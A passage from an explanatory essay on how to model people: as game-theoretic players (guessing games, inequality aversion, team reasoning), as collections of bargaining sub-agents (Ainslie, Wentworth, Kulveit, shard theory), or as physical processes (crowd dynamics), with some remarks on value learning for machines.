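Ultimatum offers depend on both what people want and what they expect of each other. A guessing game isolates the expectations, because every player just wants to win. In the experiments in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel 1995), each person in a group of 15 to 18 wrote down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to two thirds of the average won 20 German marks.

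The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and nobody has a reason to guess higher than that. If everyone sees this, the target cannot exceed 44.4. If everyone sees that too, it cannot exceed 29.6, and so on down to zero. The only Nash equilibrium is for all players to choose zero.

None of the 67 players guessed zero in the first round. The average guess was 36.73, and the targets in the four sessions were between about 22 and 26. A player who had worked out the equilibrium and guessed zero would have lost to one who guessed 33.

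*Level-k reasoning* explains the first-round guesses by assuming that players carry the argument only a limited number of steps. A level-0 player picks a number without thinking about the others, so level-0 guesses average about 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and guesses 22. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth corresponded to level 3 or above. In other sessions, Nagel changed the target to half the average, which lowers the predicted level-1 and level-2 guesses to 25 and 12.5, and the players' actual guesses fell too.

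A low level need not mean poor reasoning. A mathematician who knows the equilibrium is zero but thinks the people around her will stop after one step of reasoning should guess 22. In Nagel's sessions, that would have been close to the best choice.

The players repeated the game three times with the same group. By the fourth round the median guess had dropped from around 30 to between 3 and 10, moving towards the equilibrium. The most common guess, however, stayed about two steps below the previous round's average. Nagel found that a simpler rule fitted better. Players who had not cut far enough below the previous average made a deeper cut next time, and those who had cut too far made a shallower one. Excluding players who had just won, about 73 per cent of the changes fitted this rule. The equilibrium therefore predicts the direction of the group's guesses without describing how the players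 reasoned.

### Players who make mistakes

Level-k reasoning cannot explain why responders refuse money in the ultimatum game. The responder moves last, so she doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do. Perhaps she refuses by mistake.

The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built mistakes into game theory in 1995. In their *quantal response equilibrium*, each player follows the noisy-choice rule, with reliability β, and correctly allows for the fact that the others do so too. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and let q be the probability that each player cooperates. Defecting gains a player 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if he defects, which averages 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. The rule then requires

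q = 1 / (1 + exp(β(1 + q))).

The same q appears on both sides because each player's mistakes affect how much the other gains by defecting. If β is 1, each player cooperates about 23% of the time, and if β is 3, each cooperates about 4% of the time. As β grows, the players approach the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody cooperates.

The idea that people make random mistakes predicts well when mistakes lose them little money, but it can't explain why responders refuse unfair offers. Under this idea, a responder who wants only money refuses an offer of s with probability 1 / (1 + exp(βs)). If she refuses 40 per cent of offers of 2 out of 10, the bottom of the range that Henrich and colleagues give for very low offers in industrial societies, then β is about 0.2, and she would refuse 27 per cent of even splits. But Güth and Kocher report that responders almost always accept even splits, and they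 also conclude that mistakes cannot explain why people so often refuse substantial but unfair offers.

### Envy and guilt

Fehr and Schmidt keep the players fully rational and change what they want. They assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and usually dislike being behind more than being ahead. With two players, the utility of player i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − a·max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − b·max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

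where xᵢ is her own money and xⱼ is the other player's. The number a, often called the envy weight, measures how much she minds having less, and b, the guilt weight, measures how much she minds having more.

Suppose a responder with an envy weight of 0.5 is offered 2 out of 10. The proposer would keep 8, which is 6 more than she gets, so the offer is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 to her. Refusing leaves both with nothing and is worth 0, so she refuses. For a responder with envy weight a, an offer of s below 5 is worth s − a(10 − 2s), which is positive only if s is greater than 10a/(1 + 2a). When a = 0.5, she accepts any offer above 2.5.

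Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, set out the mix of people that Fehr and Schmidt assumed. The formula gives the thresholds:

| Envy weight | Share of people | Refuses offers below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | accepts any positive offer |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.33 |
| 4 | 10% | 4.44 |

A completely selfish proposer who knows this mix should offer about a third. Nine responders in ten will then accept, so he can expect 0.9 × 6.67 = 6. Offering 4.44 would satisfy everyone but leave him only 5.56. Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that 30 per cent of people have a guilt weight of 0.25 and 40 per cent a guilt weight of 0.6. By a similar calculation, the first group should offer 4.44 and the second 5. So 70 per cent of offers should lie between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, close to the 71 per cent in the pooled data. But Fehr and Schmidt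 chose the weights to match ultimatum experiments, so this agreement is weaker support for their model than it would otherwise be.

Market games are a better test. In one experiment, nine proposers made offers to a single responder, who could accept or refuse only the highest. The losing proposers got nothing. Within five or six rounds, play in each of four countries had reached the equilibrium in which the responder takes everything. Ultimatum players in the same countries usually shared far more evenly. Fehr and Schmidt prove that their model predicts the market outcome however much weight the players give to envy and guilt. No proposer can make the result equal by himself, so even one who hates inequality does better to outbid the rest. This is good evidence for modelling people as players, since nobody could tell from a proposer's tastes alone, without knowing which game he was in, whether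 he would end up offering half or everything.

It is less clear what the weights measure. Averaging over 40 articles, Nunnari and Pozzi estimate an envy weight of 0.467, which implies that a typical responder refuses less than about 2.4 out of 10. But about 40 per cent of the individual estimates were zero or negative, and studies of strategic games gave higher envy weights than studies in which one person chose between allocations. A mere dislike of having less shouldn't depend on whether an opponent was responsible. Yet Van Damme notes that responders are more likely to accept a 9–1 split when chance produced it than when a proposer chose it. Responders apparently care what the proposer meant by the offer. Fehr and Schmidt knew that intentions mattered but left them out to keep the mathematics manageable.

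Dislike of inequality still explains a good deal of how people behave. In a trust experiment reported in *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) doubled the amount that the first player held at the start. The proportion of second players who chose to share fell from 44.1 to 20.3 per cent, as inequality aversion would predict. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude from a review of the field that purely selfish people are a minority. But Güth and Kocher concede that, after thirty years of experiments, economists still cannot predict from a person's observable characteristics how she will play the ultimatum game.

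### Hi-Lo

In the game Hi-Lo, two people who cannot communicate each choose High or Low. Each gets 10 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. High is obviously the right choice, but standard game theory has trouble explaining why.

Both choosing High is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing Low. A player should choose High if she thinks the other will do so with a probability above 1/11. To predict his choice, she has to consider what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do. Even if both are perfectly rational and each knows that the other is, this reasoning may never give them a reason to choose High.

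The problem remains even if the players care about each other and want to maximise their joint winnings, because the payoffs just become 20 and 2. Level-k reasoning gives the right answer, because a level-1 player expects the other player to choose at random, so she gets 5 on average from High and only 0.5 from Low. But she has to assume that the other player isn't thinking, and High seems just as obviously right when both players know that they both are. A theorist could also add a rule that players choose whichever equilibrium is better for both, but this states the conclusion and doesn't explain why an individual should follow the rule.

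The problem arises outside Hi-Lo too. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a guilt weight of 0.6. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Each player will cooperate if she expects the other to, and defect if she expects him to defect. Inequality aversion therefore makes mutual cooperation possible, but it gives neither player a reason to expect the other to cooperate.

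The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people in such games sometimes ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" In *team reasoning*, a player works out which combination of choices would be best for the group, then does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is High and High, so she chooses High without needing to predict the other player's choice first.

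Bacharach and Sugden differ over what leads someone to reason this way. Bacharach thinks it depends on whether she identifies psychologically with the group, which features of the situation can encourage. Sugden puts more weight on assurance, arguing that a member has reason to do her part only if she can be confident that the others are reasoning as she is. People's choice of High does not show that either is right, since level-k reasoning predicts the same choice. Experiments on contributions to a common fund provide somewhat better evidence. Fehr and Schmidt cite some in which people came close to full cooperation when they could talk beforehand, although talking changed nobody's payoffs. Talking may have turned separate players into a team, but it may also have given people who dislike inequality a reason to expect cooperation from each other.

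### Whether "we" is a player

A player, in the sense used so far, chooses based on what the others will do. Someone reasoning as a member of a team instead chooses her part in a plan, without asking what would be best for her alone. We could say that the pair is now a composite agent and she is carrying out its decision. On this description Hi-Lo is hardly a game, since one agent is choosing the better of two outcomes.

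A defender of the player model can answer that the team must still form. Each person has to judge whether the other is thinking as "we", and on Sugden's account should do their part only if confident that the other is. This seems right, but it means that payoffs alone do not determine who the players are. Standard game theory begins with a list of players, and if people can move between "I" and "we", a theorist needs an account of who the players are before writing that list. Azaria gives the everyday example of a married couple who may raise their children as a team while each puts his or her own career first. They could discuss who will stay at home with a sick child either as a team or as individuals. Some theorists also treat one person as several players.

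### Partners and opponents

Azaria complains that designers of machines that deal with people usually assume one of two extremes. In a fully cooperative setting, the person and the machine have the same goals. In a *zero-sum* game, their goals are exactly opposed, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Either way, the designer doesn't need to find out what the person wants, because the machine's goal already determines it.

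Real dealings with people seldom fit either assumption. Two friends playing chess both want to win, but they usually want to enjoy the evening too. A shop's chatbot is meant both to help the customer and to sell her something, and a navigation app may send a driver down a certain street to collect data about it. Other designers avoid the two extremes by fitting a fixed model to records of human behaviour, but they then face the problem of the car on the highway.

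Azaria proposes, among other things, that the machine maximise a weighted sum of its own utility and the person's. He argues that this can help even a machine that serves only its owner. The machine's model of the person will be wrong in places, and when she departs from it, she will probably do so in ways that suit her. Giving some weight to her goals partly allows for this. He reports that the method worked in his earlier research, though the paper is mainly a call for more work.

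The machine still has to learn the person's utility. Azaria suggests surveying people and asking them why they acted as they did, but warns that they may not know or may answer strategically. For example, a driver who would accept a ten-minute detour has a reason to tell the navigation app that she would accept only two minutes.

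## The view that a person is made of several agents

A *parts model* treats one person as several agents with different aims whose interaction produces what she does. Suppose a smoker resolves on Monday to refuse cigarettes at Saturday's party, then accepts one on Saturday. Her Monday and Saturday selves have different aims, and each affects what the other gets, so we could describe them as two players in a game. Some theorists take the parts to be the same person at different times, while others think that several parts are active in her at once. Sotala (2019) calls the idea of a person as one agent with beliefs and goals a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplification that doesn't fully hide the details underneath.

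### Bargaining between successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie developed the best-known account of a person as a series of selves. Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, starts from experiments on how people and other animals value rewards that they have to wait for. The results fit a hyperbola,

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay, k measures impatience and V is what the reward is worth now. If we measure D in days and set k at 1, this becomes V = A/(1 + D).

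Suppose a cigarette is worth 55 to the smoker when she smokes it, and the benefit of abstaining is worth 100 but arrives a day later.

| When she compares them | Cigarette | Benefit of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the party | 55/11 = 5 | 100/12 = 8.3 |
| At the party | 55 | 100/2 = 50 |

Her preference changes from abstaining ten days ahead to smoking at the party, and she is sincere both times. With these numbers, the change comes a little over five hours before the cigarette.

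A constant discount rate would not produce this reversal. In *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (2005), Ainslie contrasts his view with conventional theories, in which a governing faculty such as the ego discounts the future at a constant rate. If every day of delay halved a reward's value, the cigarette would outweigh the benefit by 55 to 50 at the party and by the same proportion ten days earlier, so the smoker would never have made the resolution.

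She can protect her resolution by staying away from parties, or by telling her friends about it so that breaking it would embarrass her. Ainslie argues that people mostly rely on something else. They treat each choice as a test case, which tells them how they will choose on similar occasions. If the smoker believes that tonight's choice will settle this party and two more, ten and twenty days from now, she has to compare two series:

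- Smoking: 55 + 55/11 + 55/21 = 62.6
- Abstaining: 100/2 + 100/12 + 100/22 = 62.9

Abstaining now has the slightly higher total. If the choice covered only two parties, smoking would still have the higher total, 60 to 58.3. Grouping choices in this way, called *bundling*, would not help someone who discounted at a constant rate, because the later parties would increase both totals by the same proportion.

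However, she could also smoke tonight and abstain at the other two parties, which is worth 55 + 8.3 + 4.5 = 67.9, more than either of the other series. Refusing tonight makes sense only if a cigarette now would make her much more likely to smoke later. Tonight's cigarette gains her 5, and abstaining at both later parties is worth 5.26 more to her now than smoking at both. So smoking tonight would have to lower her chance of abstaining at each later party by at least 95 percentage points. If she thinks ten parties are at stake instead of three, a fall of 46 points is enough.

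Ainslie compares the smoker's position to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defecting once puts later cooperation at risk. Her later selves can't retaliate against tonight's self, who will be gone by then, but smoking tonight gives her a reason to expect less of them. This makes excuses valuable. If it is her birthday and she can believe that birthdays don't count, she can enjoy the cigarette and still expect to abstain next time. If she later stops believing the excuse, one lapse may turn into many. Ainslie cites an experiment in which researchers gave alcoholic volunteers either an alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. Volunteers who believed they had drunk alcohol felt a craving, but the alcohol itself had no such effect. This suggests that expectations alone can cause a collapse of self-control.

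On this account, an addict who has broken every kind of promise to herself is in something like bankruptcy, because she can't believe any new promise she makes. The advice of Alcoholics Anonymous to resolve to stay sober one day at a time then makes sense as a way to start bargaining with herself again when she has very little self-trust.

### Testing the bargain

The arithmetic of bundling has some experimental support. In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) gave 302 smokers hypothetical choices about money. They estimated how long each smoker would have to wait before $900 lost half its value, and used that delay in the main task. Each smoker then chose between a smaller total sooner and $900 later, with each total split into one, three or nine equal payments. Smokers valued the later option more when it came in three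 or nine payments than when it came in one. A second group choosing between losses showed a larger effect. Going from three payments to nine made no clear difference, although the formula predicts a further increase.

The smokers committed to the whole series with a single choice, so this experiment tests how people add up delayed rewards, but not whether they can hold themselves to a series when free to change their minds. A systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, describes two experiments that come closer to testing this. Some participants chose each time between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Others had the same freedom, but the experimenters suggested that their first choice would usually predict the later ones. A third group had to make one choice for the whole series. The suggestion alone made people more patient, though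 requiring a single choice had a larger effect. Participants may partly have been trying to please the experimenters, but the result is what Ainslie's account predicts, since the suggestion changed none of the rewards.

Ainslie's account is much less useful for predicting what a particular person will do. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, he says that bargaining requires no separate faculty of will and no conflict between the goals of different brain centres. But he also says that we can't derive a unique preference from a person's incentives. Two smokers with the same discounting parameter k and the same payoffs may behave differently because one expects to abstain and the other expects to fail, and each would be right. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2012), he makes the damaging concession that people experience themselves as "basically unitary" and that, if bundling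 is central to forming intentions, it is surprising how few people have noticed it.

A defender of the single-optimiser model might reply that Ainslie's selves are hardly separate agents. They share a body, a memory and a set of tastes, and differ only in when they evaluate the same rewards. We could equally describe the smoker as one woman who discounts the future inconsistently. But we would then need to explain why she tries to predict and restrain her later choices, and the most natural way to describe that is to treat her present and future selves as players in a game.

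### Three parts and a vote

Only one of Ainslie's selves is present at each choice. If several parts are present together, what the person does depends as much on the rule for settling their differences as on the parts themselves. Suppose the smoker can smoke, abstain or leave the party, and she has three parts. The first craves nicotine and is enjoying the company. The second worries about her health. The third is shy and would rather go home, but if it has to stay, it would like a cigarette to hold.

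| Part | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | Smoke | Abstain | Leave |
| Health | Abstain | Leave | Smoke |
| Shyness | Leave | Smoke | Abstain |

Each part has a complete and transitive ranking. If the three parts vote on the options two at a time, every vote is two to one. Craving and shyness prefer smoking to abstaining, craving and health prefer abstaining to leaving, and health and shyness prefer leaving to smoking. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no utility function describes the woman as a whole, and the dean who extracted bribes from the academic could also extract them from her.

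What she does depends on which two options she compares first. If she first compares smoking with abstaining, smoking wins but then loses to leaving, so she goes home. If she first compares smoking with leaving, leaving wins but then loses to abstaining, so she stays and doesn't smoke. If she first compares abstaining with leaving, abstaining wins but then loses to smoking, so she smokes. A host could therefore change her behaviour by choosing when to offer to call her a taxi.

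The circle arises from majority voting, and other rules avoid it. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan 2022) states a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about individuals and the society they form, which applies equally to parts and a person. If the options involve risk, the person and each of her parts maximise expected utility, and she follows her parts whenever they all agree, then her utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. She would then behave exactly like a single optimiser, and nobody could tell from her choices that she had parts.

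The parts would show in a person's behaviour if their weights changed. Suppose that a smoker's craving gives smoking a utility of 10 and abstaining 0, while her concern for her health gives smoking 0 and abstaining 6. At home, health has twice the weight of craving, so abstaining wins by 12 to 10. At a party the weights are equal, and smoking wins by 10 to 6. A bias term could reproduce this behaviour, but only by treating her choices in one of the two places as mistaken. In the parts model, she wants both to smoke and to be healthy in both places. Her behaviour does not show how much weight each part ought to have, so someone who hopes to help her has to judge that separately.

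### Parts that can refuse

Unanimity is a stricter rule than majority voting. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, became interested in it through financial markets. It is hard to make money from a market through a cycle of trades that returns it to where it started, yet economists generally doubt that any single utility function describes a market. Wentworth argued that this is because traders accept only exchanges they like, so the market moves only when everyone involved consents. He went on to argue that any system that has incomplete preferences but cannot be exploited can likewise be viewed as a committee of utility maximisers who each have a veto.

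The set of utility functions used earlier to represent Sartre's young man is such a committee. Wentworth adds that when its members disagree, the system keeps whatever it has. Suppose the smoker has one part that wants cigarettes and another that wants to stop, and each can block a change. She might never buy a packet if she has none at home, and never throw one away if she does. To predict what she will do, we would have to know how she reached her current situation as well as which options she faces.

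But the young man could have incomplete preferences without being made of several agents. The committee only reproduces his choices, so it is no better evidence of how his mind works than a utility function is when economists claim only that people act "as if" they maximize it.

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind about whether such committees would last. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that the members would do better to make a deal, and that the deal would turn them into something like a single optimiser. In their example, the two of them have to share a pizza and assign these utilities to the toppings:

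| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John refuses. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David refuses. As with Sartre's young man, their disagreement is not the same as indifference, because improving the pizza from mushroom to pepperoni doesn't settle how it compares with anchovy.

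Suppose John and David expect ten evenings on which they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and twenty on which they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, John's utilities add up to 40 and David's to 70. If both give them up, they eat anchovy on ten evenings and pepperoni on twenty. John's total rises to 70, but David's does not change, so David has no reason to agree.

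The solution is for John to give up his veto and for a coin toss to decide whether David gives up his. On average, they still eat anchovy on twenty evenings, and on ten others they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom. John can expect 50 and David 80, so both gain. After the toss, whatever the result, a single utility function can describe how the pair will choose among these three toppings. Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar contract is available whenever one option is better than another and a third is not comparable with either.

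Wentworth and Lorell admit several weaknesses. The members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they accept or refuse a pizza. They must also have similar beliefs about which offers are coming, or they may not find odds that suit them both. The two also point out, awkwardly for economists, that if a market really has incomplete preferences, its traders are missing out on gains, and someone could make money by arranging the contracts.

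The argument faces a further difficulty when applied to a person, because no court can enforce an agreement between the parts of a mind as it could a signed agreement between John and David. Ainslie's smoker can make a bargain with her later selves, but it lasts only while she expects them to keep it, and a good excuse can undo it. We should therefore expect a person's parts to merge into a single optimiser only to the extent that she can trust herself to keep such bargains.

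### What game theory leaves out

Signing their contract does not change what John and David want, but many groups do change what their members want. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Jan Kulveit co-founded at Charles University in Prague, gives the example of a group that turns its followers into cultists. The followers become less able to pursue their own aims, while the group becomes more able to pursue its aims. In a firm, a close-knit team may compete with management for its members' loyalty.

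According to the research group, nearly all of game theory concerns "horizontal" relations between agents at the same level, such as two firms or two employees. It has no comparable mathematics for the "vertical" relations between a composite agent and its parts. Social choice theory, which studies voting and similar procedures, covers influence in only one direction, because it takes the individuals' preferences as given and combines them into a collective preference. Models of a market and its traders allow influence in both directions but cover too few kinds of influence.

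Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, sets three requirements for a better theory:

- It should describe parts and wholes as the same type of thing, so that a whole can in turn be part of something larger. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract is not an agent.
- It should be rich enough for real cases, including conflicts between levels and wholes that gain power at the expense of their parts.
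- What it describes should have something like goals and beliefs. Kulveit thinks that one existing formalism, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, is better at representing actions than either of these.

He counts something as a composite agent if it is useful to take Dennett's intentional stance towards both the whole and its parts. He also sees promise in active inference, a neuroscience approach that treats agents as predictors, because it expresses beliefs and goals as one type of thing.

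To illustrate the first requirement, suppose that each part's goal is a probability distribution over what the smoker will do. Craving gives smoking 0.8 and abstaining 0.2, while health gives them 0.1 and 0.9. We can combine the two by multiplying the probabilities for each option, taking the square root, and rescaling so the results add up to 1. Smoking gets √0.08 = 0.283 and abstaining √0.18 = 0.424, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6. The whole now has a goal of the same type as its parts, and we could combine it with her friends' goals in the same way. If utility is the logarithm of probability, this is the same as adding the parts' utilities with equal weights, which is one of the weighted sums that Harsanyi's theorem allows. But this method fails Kulveit's second requirement, because it can't show her resolution gradually weakening her craving.

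The research group's deliberately simple model of a person consists of parts with different utility functions, one model of the world that they all share, and a rule for combining what they want, such as voting. In the smoker's case, the part that craves cigarettes and the part that values health would have the same beliefs about what cigarettes do to her lungs and differ only in how much it matters to them. This seems too simple, because people who want a cigarette are often more optimistic about the risks than they were that morning, and a shared model of the world doesn't allow for this. Kulveit himself wants the eventual theory to allow different beliefs at different levels.

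Even the simple model raises a difficulty for value learning. A machine built to give the smoker what she wants might act on each part's wishes separately, on whatever her rule for combining them currently produces, or on some agreement the parts could reach. These options can lead to very different outcomes, and the research group complains that designers often choose one without noticing. Some choices would also give the machine a reason to make her more consistent than she is.

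Kulveit believes that people differ in how they deal with their parts. Some suppress many of their own motives, which he calls an "internal dictatorship", while he aims for cooperation in which his desires can "trust the whole". He would like a theory precise enough to define what being kind to one's parts means. He bases his comparison on himself and people he knows, and offers no data on how common each arrangement is or which works better.

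### Shards and coalitions

*Shard theory* proposes that learning produces the parts of a mind. One of its developers, summarising the theory in a comment on the research group's announcement, imagines an artificial neural network with three layers, which its designers reward for solving mathematical problems, helping people and manipulating people. If each layer handles one of these tasks, and each reward changes only the layer that earned it, the layers will develop different values. The training would proceed in the same way whether we called the network one agent or three.

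Real learning is much messier, so the theory has no fixed list of parts. A shard is a cluster of value-driven processes with vague edges. Applied to the smoker, this suggests that years of pleasant cigarettes at parties strengthened whatever processes were guiding her behaviour at the time, and that these now push her towards smoking mainly at parties. New values have to be reconciled with old ones. Someone who adopts utilitarianism to decide where to donate may find that it also has implications for stealing and killing. Her older values will then lead her to limit it to charity, modify it or reject it.

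Kulveit replied that shards seemed basically the same as the parts he had described in earlier work. He calls a part an agent if describing it in terms of beliefs and desires is efficient, and boundaries drawn this way are bound to be fluid. This makes the theory more plausible as biology but harder to use, because we can assign Harsanyi's weights or Wentworth's vetoes only if we can count the parts.

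Richard Ngo, who has proposed a related theory of *coalitional agency*, objects to the word "hierarchical". A theory with three layers that do different jobs is hierarchical, but he wants one that applies in the same way at every scale, as it would to an alliance, its countries and their provinces. He has also tentatively suggested treating the competing outlooks within one mind as traders. They would earn wealth by making good predictions and guiding decisions, then spend it to influence which values the mind uses to judge its options. This would explain where the weights come from, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

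### When several agents have one intention

Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Kulveit's essay, *Hierarchical Agency*, is not entirely convinced that hierarchy is the right way to look at the problem. But she agrees that we need to know when a system of agents counts as one agent, and offers a toy definition. An agent chooses a decision d from a set D. The world is in some state w, and a known process G determines how likely each outcome o is, given d and w. Let ζ(d) be the agent's belief about the state of the world if it chooses d, and let u be a utility function. We can credit the agent with this belief and this utility function if the decision it actually made is the only one that maximises

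E[u(o)], with w drawn from ζ(d) and o drawn from G(d, w).

We can treat a decision as intentional only if some combination of a belief and a utility function would make it the single best choice. We apply the same test to a group by taking its members' decisions together and treating everyone outside the group as part of the world.

In Kosoy's example, two agents can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin. If both toss, each may have an intention. For example, the first agent may want the two results to match, and believe that the other will choose the opposite side if she chooses heads or tails, but toss if she tosses. Tossing is then her only best decision, because it produces a match half the time, while choosing heads or tails never does.

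The pair, however, has no joint intention. Two tosses make the four possible results equally likely, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the four utilities. At least one result must be at least as good as that average, and the pair could have guaranteed it by choosing it. Tossing is therefore never uniquely best for them, whatever they want. If they both choose heads instead, they do have a joint intention, because that choice is uniquely best under a utility function that prefers two heads to every other result.

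The definition is too broad. Two strangers in different cities who both choose heads would satisfy it, for the same reason that some utility function fits any sequence of cigarettes. Kosoy calls the definition extremely simplistic and expects a full theory to need much more mathematics. She also points out that a good answer might make the parts unimportant for value learning, because we might be able to treat a person as one agent even if that person is made of several.

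### Whether the parts behave like agents

A commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that a group of agents is a very poor model of a human mind, and that computer scientists like the idea far more than neuroscientists do. A critic with a background in computational neuroscience has similarly argued that a person is one agent who switches between goals, which compete for the person's attention but don't plan against each other.

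Charlie Steiner, who writes about value learning, accepts that people have many conflicting preferences but denies that these conflicts usually involve bargaining. If he had to decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of several, his wish to save lives would conflict with his wish not to kill. But he would not resolve the conflict by pushing the lever one way for a while in exchange for pushing it the other way later. He thinks people do sometimes act as if they were made of several agents, for example when they hide temptations from themselves or promise themselves a treat for doing the housework. But he expects most conflicts between preferences to be more like the conflict between two descriptions of what a thermostat is trying to do.

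Steiner's distinction is useful. An agent, in the relevant sense, responds to what the other agents will do. The smoker's craving and her concern for her health could have different strengths, and even take turns controlling her, without either responding to what the other will do. The weighted sum of utilities describes that situation well, and we can call its terms preferences instead of parts without losing anything.

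The commenter's objection was a reply to two points Kulveit had made about his project. He had said that a composite agent need not be more powerful than its parts. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, has some agency of its own, but not much. He had also said that he mainly wants mathematics that specifies how a mind's values should be allowed to change, rather than an answer to a question in psychology. He wants this partly because words such as "honesty" may not keep their meaning when engineers train a powerful AI system on them. This is a good reason to develop the theory, but it doesn't show that human minds are made of several agents.

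His own criterion would allow a test. If a craving is an agent, we should predict the smoker's behavior better by asking what the craving expects and what it would accept in exchange than by measuring its strength. The experiments in which a mere suggestion made people more patient are some evidence of this kind for Ainslie's successive selves. Wentworth's and Kulveit's arguments about parts that are active at the same time rest instead on mathematics, analogies with firms and markets, and introspection.

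## The view that a person is a physical process

An anaesthetist uses the smoker's weight, the drug and the dose to predict when she will lose consciousness. He doesn't need to attribute expectations to her craving, and his answer is the same whether she is one agent or several. The view that a person is a physical process generalises from cases like this. People consist of the same matter as everything else, so a complete description of a person and her surroundings, together with the laws of physics, should be enough to predict what she will do, apart from any randomness in the laws themselves. Dennett calls the belief that this would always work in principle "a dogma of the physical sciences".

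Nobody has a complete physical description of a person. A more practical argument is that physical models still work when explanations in terms of wants fail. Dennett points out that we can't draw the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier, and he thinks that fatigue and malfunction can similarly make it impossible to describe people in terms of beliefs and desires. Physics still applies to the amplifier. Similarly, a stroke on the left side of the brain can weaken the right arm, whatever the patient is trying to do with it. A model that follows the actual causes of behaviour is also more likely to hold in conditions that nobody has observed.

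### A crowd that moves in circles

For *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (2025), Gu, Guiselin and colleagues filmed the crowd that gathers in Pamplona every 6 July for the opening of the San Fermín festival. More than 5,000 people squeeze into a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide. In the last hour before the opening, the density rises steadily to nearly six people per square metre. Once it passes about four, groups of hundreds of people start to move together, each person tracing a loop about every 18 seconds. Nothing they can see or hear sets this rhythm, and they circle clockwise as often as anticlockwise.

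To explain the motion, Gu and colleagues treat the crowd as a continuous material and apply Newton's second law:

ρ dv/dt = f(walls) + f(ground),

where ρ is the crowd's density, v is its velocity, and the two forces come from the confining walls and from friction with the ground. They worked out the form of these forces from symmetry and their measurements, "without resorting to behavioural hypothesis". After the opening, a security team split the crowd in two, and each half circled faster. Across all the crowds they studied, the frequency was inversely proportional to the width of the space. They found the same motion in recordings of the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, just before a fatal crush, and suggest that organisers could watch for it as a warning.

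This is a success for a model that includes no wants, though more than one mechanism can produce such circles. In *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026), simulated pedestrians with a simple coupling between legs and body also end up circling in step, about once every 12 seconds. Further measurements might show which mechanism is responsible, but *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) notes that data from dense crowds are difficult to collect.

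A few seconds before the festival opens, everyone in the square stops moving and raises a red handkerchief. Anybody who knows the custom could predict this, but the equation does not.

### Walking as a response to forces

On an ordinary street people have room to go where they like, and a physical model has to allow for that. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, give each walker an equation of motion. Without some refinements, it is

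dv/dt = (v⁰ − v)/τ + Σ f(other walkers) + Σ f(walls).

Here v is her actual velocity, v⁰ is her desired velocity, and τ is roughly the time she takes to return to v⁰ after a disturbance. The other terms represent a push away from people and walls that gets stronger the closer she is to them.

In the simulations, desired speeds averaged 1.34 metres per second and τ was half a second. If someone slows a typical walker to 0.84 metres per second, the first term accelerates her at (1.34 − 0.84)/0.5 = 1 metre per second squared. A wall one metre away pushes her sideways at about 0.3 metres per second squared, and a wall half a metre away at about 4. People outside her field of view affect her half as much as people within it.

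Simulated walkers heading in opposite directions along a walkway sorted themselves into lanes, as real pedestrians do. The number of lanes grew linearly with the walkway's width, reaching about four at 10 metres. At a narrow door, once one walker got through, others heading the same way could easily follow, until pressure from the group on the far side reversed the flow. The lanes form in this model because each walker reacts to whoever is near, and nobody plans anything, whereas a game theorist might explain lanes as a convention that saves everyone trouble.

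The first term of Helbing and Molnár's equation already represents something the walker wants. It contains a desired velocity, which points towards her destination, and the modeller has to supply both the destination and the speed. Helbing and Molnár acknowledge that a social force measures a walker's motivation to act and is not exerted on her body by her surroundings. *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds* makes the same point. Helbing and Molnár think walkers respond automatically because experience has taught them which reaction works best. They leave the choice of destination to decision theory.

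The repulsive forces seem to involve expectations as well. Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014), in *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*, analysed 1,500 recorded paths. Two people walking side by side hardly react to each other, while two people on a collision course start to swerve when they are still far apart. The distance between them matters less than the time T until they would collide if neither changed course. Karamouzas and colleagues found that the energy of the interaction is approximately

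E = k exp(−T/3)/T²,

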